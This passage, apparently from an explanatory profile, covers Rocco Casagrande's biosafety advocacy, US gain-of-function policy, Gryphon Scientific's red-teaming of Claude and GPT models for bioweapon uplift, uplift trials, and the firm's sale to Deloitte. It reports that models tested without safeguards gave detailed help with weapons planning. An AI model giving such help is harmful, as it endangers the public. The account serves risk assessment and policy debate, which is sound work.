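The panel's main finding, which was close to Gryphon's, was that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It defined this subset as work likely to produce a virus that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that a federal group review such projects before they were funded, and approve them only if the benefits justified the risks and no safer method could answer the same question. Casagrande objected from the public seats that the draft did not fit his team's findings on experiments in which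 viruses evade immunity. The panel made no recorded change on that point. In response to a comment from his colleague Ryan Ritterson, it did add near misses to a proposed national system for collecting data on laboratory accidents.

White House guidance followed in January 2017, and that December the government lifted the pause and began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. A broader policy came out in May 2024. Even then, as Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate, everyday biosafety in publicly funded research rested mainly on two guidance documents, which laboratories must follow largely as a condition of federal grants. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The deadline passed without one, so at the start of 2026, as in early 2015, a pause was in force and the new rules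 had not been issued.

### The case for experiments

Unlike most of the people arguing about the study, Casagrande concluded from it that nobody had the data to settle the argument, and that much of the data would be easy to get.

Ritterson and Casagrande wrote in 2017 that human error dominated their accident model. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. Mistakes after an exposure, such as panicking or failing to report it, could make the consequences much worse. Earlier risk assessments had measured equipment failures in detail but either ignored human error or assigned it a single flat rate.

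They modeled their proposed reform on aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration then created a no-fault system for reporting mistakes. By the time of the article, the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Better aircraft and training must have contributed, so the decline does not show how much reporting alone would achieve in laboratories.

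They asked for a national reporting system and $5 million a year for research and tracking, about 0.1 percent of the federal infectious disease institute's budget. They also worried that the accident database would be forgotten, because the White House guidance had left it out. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, published in September 2026, still states that laboratory accidents are probably undercounted because reporting is not mandatory.

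In *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, a 2019 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Casagrande argued that the power to manipulate life was growing faster than knowledge of how to do it safely. He put the cost of the initial research at $10 million a year, according to Pandora Report's summary. In his 2023 testimony to the House, he asked for $60 million, which would also have paid for safety standards and training.

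In the same testimony, Casagrande said laboratories had always added new precautions on top of old ones because nobody knew which of them worked. Experiments could identify the ones that were "simply theater," he said, and laboratories could then stop paying for them. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, from a project by the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and Chatham House, supports his argument, warning that unnecessary measures can distract workers and unsound ones can give them false confidence.

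Such experiments can be cheap. At the Brookings event in 2025, Casagrande described work that Gryphon had done with a grant from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Gryphon's survey of private laboratories. Laboratories in low- and middle-income countries took part, and the total cost was thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The main expense was staff time, since people had to repeat a tedious task hundreds of times to see how often a rare mistake occurred.

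Hundreds of repetitions are enough to estimate the rates of many of the ordinary mistakes that lead to laboratory infections, and a fault tree requires those rates. Infections themselves are far too rare to measure this way. If 300 attempts produce no mistake, the true rate is probably below one in 100, but it could be anywhere under that. Workers may be more careful when they know somebody is counting, so the measured rates could be a little low.

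### Has the United States really spent under $1 million?

Casagrande also told the Brookings audience that the United States had spent "much less than a million dollars" on empirical biosafety research in 20 years. He gave no source, and nobody seems to have published a total to check the figure against.

Other specialists agree that there was little money for biosafety research. *A Biosafety Agenda to Spur Biotechnology Development and Prevent Accidents* (2017) says that little was being funded or performed, and *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) says that the country had no applied biosafety research programme. The 2023 article is only partly independent evidence, since it cites Casagrande's 2019 brief on the shortage of funding. The government at least accepted that there were gaps in the research, since a White House council published a plan to close them, NSTC's *Evidence-Based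 Laboratory Biorisk Management S&T Roadmap* (2022).

Overall spending on biosafety was much higher. The CDC gave $21 million over three fiscal years to improve biosafety and biosecurity in 62 state, local and territorial laboratories, according to the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL, 2019). Much of that paid for things like biosafety officers, which Casagrande would not count as research. His figure is plausible if it covers only experiments on how accidents happen and what prevents them. Under a slightly wider definition that included tests of protective equipment or decontamination, a few ordinary federal grants over two decades would push the total past $1 million. His figure is best treated as an informed estimate from someone whose firm did this kind of research.

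## How did Casagrande come to test AI models, and what followed at Deloitte?

In February 2023 Gryphon began working with the developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had asked the firm to red-team its models, which means having experts probe them for ways they could cause or assist harm. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement*, described the work to a Senate forum on AI that December. By then Gryphon was also writing tests that developers could rerun on each new model, helping with controlled experiments, and drafting biosecurity policies for the models.

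### What the red team found

Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge a person would need to develop and use a biological weapon, focusing on the gaps most likely to stop an attacker. The most capable models of the time gave useful, accurate and detailed answers at every stage, though not every time. They could help a trained scientist with the parts of the work that a scientific career doesn't cover, and a novice with the science itself. A team member who had done postdoctoral research on a virus that could cause a pandemic found that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus at a postdoc's level.

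A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked each question at least ten times. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. A novice usually can't pick out the one good answer in ten, as an expert can, and a weapons project needs a long run of right answers. If a model is right 80 percent of the time at each of ten independent steps, it gets all ten right only about 11 percent of the time.

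Casagrande was more worried about the trend. Working with the developers, Gryphon asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times of versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. That many repeats give a precise success rate for those questions, but they can't show how long the improvement will continue. Casagrande told the Senate forum that a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk low, and that within another year models that could truly help an attacker might be available.

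Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a July blog post, covers the same period. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours, about four weeks' work for one person, testing a model without the monitoring that protects the public version. Anthropic did not name the experts, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified Gryphon as the contractor. The testers got expert-level answers infrequently in most areas and more often in others, and they saw signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic thought the added risk was probably small but worried that it could become real within two to three years. It also found that fairly simple changes in training, along with automated filters, reduced harmful answers.

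That forecast has held up well, at least in the developers' judgment. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help and released it under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar precaution, taken without definitive evidence that it was needed. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that by 2026 Anthropic treated several models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, so its assessments focused on whether AI could replace or speed up expert researchers.

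### The box at the White House

Casagrande briefed White House officials on the risk in the spring of 2023, while the first tests were still under way. He brought a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, that held a dozen test tubes of ingredients, chosen with a chatbot's help, for a dangerous pathogen. The ingredients were not infectious, and making them so would have taken skilled laboratory work.

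Published versions of the story differ on which chatbot was involved and how much of the work Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, did. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) has the opening of Bloomberg's account, and *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), by a chemist who blogs as Chemjobber, quotes more of it. Hiebert (2025) retold the episode for a Canadian think tank in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*. The newest version is in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

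| Account | Chatbot | Esvelt's part | Casagrande's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 2024 | Claude | Bought the synthetic DNA after Casagrande turned to him | Assembled the box and took it to the briefing |
| Hiebert, 2025 | Claude | Not mentioned | Took the container to the briefing |
| The New York Times, 2026 | ChatGPT | Questioned the chatbot, filled the tubes and packed the box | Not named; "a colleague" took the box |

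The chatbot was more likely Claude, because Gryphon was testing it for Anthropic at the time, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings. Hiebert's version adds little support, since he wrote a year after Bloomberg and may have relied on its report. Esvelt's role is harder to determine. He has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he could have put the same questions to both companies' chatbots. Two people who prepared a box together may also honestly remember differently who did what.

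The demonstration showed officials that a chatbot could suggest a dangerous pathogen and advise on buying the materials, and that the materials were fairly easy to get. But the people who followed the advice were an MIT genetic engineer and a biologist with two decades in biosecurity, who could tell good advice from bad. A DNA seller also had good reason to trust an order from Esvelt. Nobody turned the ingredients into a virus or compared the chatbot's advice with what the same two people could have found through a search engine.

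Casagrande's box was probably better evidence of a weakness in DNA sales than of what AI adds. Trained scientists can rebuild some viruses from synthetic DNA, which is why he had earlier led the study behind the government's guidance on screening DNA orders. Hiebert was wrong to write that the stunt confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. Chemjobber was too dismissive in writing that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak.

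### Does a chatbot help more than the internet?

Casagrande acknowledged in his Senate statement that red-teaming could not show how much AI would help an attacker. An attacker might find the same information online or in a library, and might not be able to use it anyway. Measuring the added help, which researchers call uplift, requires comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't.

The RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran one such comparison with Gryphon's help. Teams with similar training planned a biological attack on paper, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Casagrande told the Senate forum that the teams with AI had planned the operational side significantly better, but that the scientific side was no different. He said this might be because the models made too many errors to support a long scientific plan, or because the researchers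 did not know how to use them well. He called the findings preliminary because there were few teams. RAND, however, concluded in its published study that language models did not at that time increase access to information, according to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).

OpenAI's paper reported a larger trial, for which the company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people at student level. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4, its leading model, as well as the internet. The other half had only the internet. Gryphon's specialists wrote the scoring guides and five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. A Gryphon virologist graded the answers without knowing who had used AI, and a second outside expert confirmed the scores.

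| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of the gains was statistically significant, but that is weak reassurance because the trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. With 25 people on each side, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations and would usually miss anything much smaller. The experts also used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their gains may not carry over to the public version. According to OpenAI, the longer answers from people with AI may have reflected how much they wrote down rather than how much they knew.

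Casagrande had complained in December that nobody had run a large enough experiment. OpenAI's trial, the largest to that date, appeared eight weeks later but did not really address his complaint, because he also wanted experiments to identify which kinds of information helped an attacker most. Developers could then control that information without restricting the rest of biology.

A more basic objection to all these tests is that planning an attack on paper is much easier than carrying one out. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programs, told Semafor that the work depends on hands-on knowledge that people acquire only in a laboratory. Casagrande told the same reporter that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. His team's findings partly answer the objection, since a model that can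 diagnose a failed experiment can give a novice some of the advice they would otherwise need from a colleague, though it can't replace practice. The New York Times described a later study, backed by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but were not particularly helpful across the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus.

Anthropic hired Gryphon to describe the kinds of misuse that models should refuse to assist. The firm held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who came up with scenarios beyond weapons, such as damage to an ecosystem, sabotage of the biotechnology industry and interference with laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Casagrande hoped this work would keep developers from defining safety too narrowly, as he thought US law had defined biological weapons in 2000.

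### The sale to Deloitte

On 29 April 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that its consulting arm had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon Scientific. In such a sale, the buyer takes over the business but not the seller's legal entity. Gryphon's specialists joined Deloitte. Deloitte did not disclose the price.

Deloitte bought Gryphon to strengthen its position in federal health work. Deloitte executives said the purchase would improve the firm's services to agencies in data analysis, biosecurity and emergency response, and the firm emphasized Gryphon's AI experience in the announcement. It planned to use Gryphon's staff in its Federal Health AI Accelerator, a program for developing AI in health. Casagrande said joining Deloitte would further Gryphon's mission of addressing critical problems in the life sciences.

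Companies often give such reasons in press releases, and Casagrande's would fit almost any sale. Deloitte's are easier to believe because they match what it bought. Gryphon's known federal contracts were too small to matter much to a firm of Deloitte's size, but a team of biologists who had tested AI models for the companies developing them was hard to find elsewhere.

Casagrande became a managing director at Deloitte, a title many people there hold. He had the same title at Gryphon, where it meant running the firm. He used the Deloitte title at the Brookings event in April 2025, and was listed as "Managing Director, Health Security" in the January 2026 speaker listing for CES, a large technology trade show in Las Vegas. There he took part in a half-hour session that Deloitte presented on using AI for good. According to the listing, he had recently become a leader in methods for making frontier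 models and biological design tools safer. There is no sign that he has changed jobs since.

### Work for developers after the sale

OpenAI continued to name Gryphon in its reports after the business was sold. It credited the firm with helping to design the biological questions and scoring guides for testing its model GPT-4o. OpenAI tested a later model, o1, with 50 questions drawn from virologists and molecular biologists whom Gryphon had found. These experts described problems from their own laboratory careers whose solutions were not widely known, so the test came closer than most to measuring the hands-on knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had in mind.

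Anthropic's later reports credit Deloitte with helping to test its models. In 2025 Anthropic gave one group Claude without its safeguards and another group only basic internet resources, and asked both to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). With eight to ten people in each group, the trial was less than half the size of OpenAI's 2024 comparison of experts. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for six other leading developers, including OpenAI, so it evidently did not count the 2024 trial. Deloitte also helped develop long virology tasks that Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, according to hugobowne, in *SecureBio*, a page of notes on the model's testing. These credits go to the firms, so it is unclear how much of the work Casagrande did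 himself.

Outsiders can't easily check the quality of these tests. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how hard the questions for o1 were, because OpenAI and Gryphon had shared no examples. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded quizzes were the only tests across the industry whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers gave too little information about the others. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a detailed scoring guide for a weapons task could help somebody carry it out, but it leaves the public relying on the company that sells the model and the contractor it pays.

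### Common standards and government purchasing

At the Brookings event, Casagrande said that many of the main AI companies were already investing heavily in safety. He worried about free riders, competitors that skip this expense and sell models that are nearly as capable and much easier to misuse. A careful company pays for tests and filters, and it loses some customers when it mistakenly refuses legitimate questions. If its rivals avoid these costs, competition will push it to cut back on safety.

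He proposed common standards for responsible conduct in the United States and internationally. He also wanted the US government to do business only with AI companies that prove their models are "relatively safe." He thought this would help American competitiveness too, because the responsible companies were mostly American.

Casagrande did not want to keep AI out of biology, and he gave the panel an example of how it could make laboratories safer. If a scientist has 100 designs for a new protein and an AI tool predicts which five are likely to fold properly, the laboratory has to make only those five, with a twentieth of the opportunities for an accident. His reasoning holds for those 100 designs, but a laboratory that saves so much time may use it to test more.

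Casagrande also thought that controls on AI would not be enough. He said that about once a month, journals still published details he would rather not see in print. Review at publication came too late, he said, because by then the scientists had done the experiment and often described it at conferences. He wanted researchers to consider misuse at the start of a project. What journals publish also matters for AI, because developers train language models on published text.

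The main weakness of the purchasing rule is that it gives the government no hold over developers that don't want federal contracts, and the models that are hardest to control often come from such developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic warned in 2023 that attackers might adapt openly available models in this way. On Casagrande's panel, Sella Nevo of RAND said that most AI models for biology were open source, and that the latest general models, including China's openly available DeepSeek R1, beat expert virologists on a new test of practical questions. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) also treats open biological tools and data as the greater concern, including those from universities, which don't sell chatbots to the government.

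So the rule would most affect the companies that Casagrande already considered responsible. It could still be worth having, because the largest developers want government business and other buyers could copy a federal standard. It would also protect a careful company competing with a careless one for the same contract, which was the problem he described. It would do much less to stop somebody from using a free model to plan an attack. For that he would need the international standards, which he did not explain how to enforce.

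Another difficulty is deciding what "relatively safe" means, since a model could be safer than its competitors and still be dangerous. Casagrande had faced this problem before, when critics of Gryphon's virus study objected that almost anything looked acceptable next to the 1918 flu. The government would have to choose a baseline, and the tests developers now publish are a poor basis for one.

Governments can also make purchasing decisions for reasons unrelated to safety. PBS's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* reported in April 2026 that President Trump had tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic, a company known for its caution. A rule with published criteria would make such decisions harder to justify, but a government that can exclude a company for being unsafe can also find other reasons to exclude it.

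Casagrande's employer has a financial interest in the proposal. Federal agencies would need advice on setting the standard and developers would need somebody to test their models against it, and Deloitte sells both services. The argument may still be right, and it fits his 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he wanted the same oversight for private and public laboratories. But the rule would work badly if developers could choose and pay the firms that certified them. Accounting has rules against a similar conflict, and Deloitte's announcement of the Gryphon purchase includes the usual notice that Deloitte may be unable to sell some services to clients whose accounts it audits. Anthropic argued in 2023 that impartial third parties should carry out national security tests of AI models. A purchasing rule would be more credible if the government chose and paid the testers.
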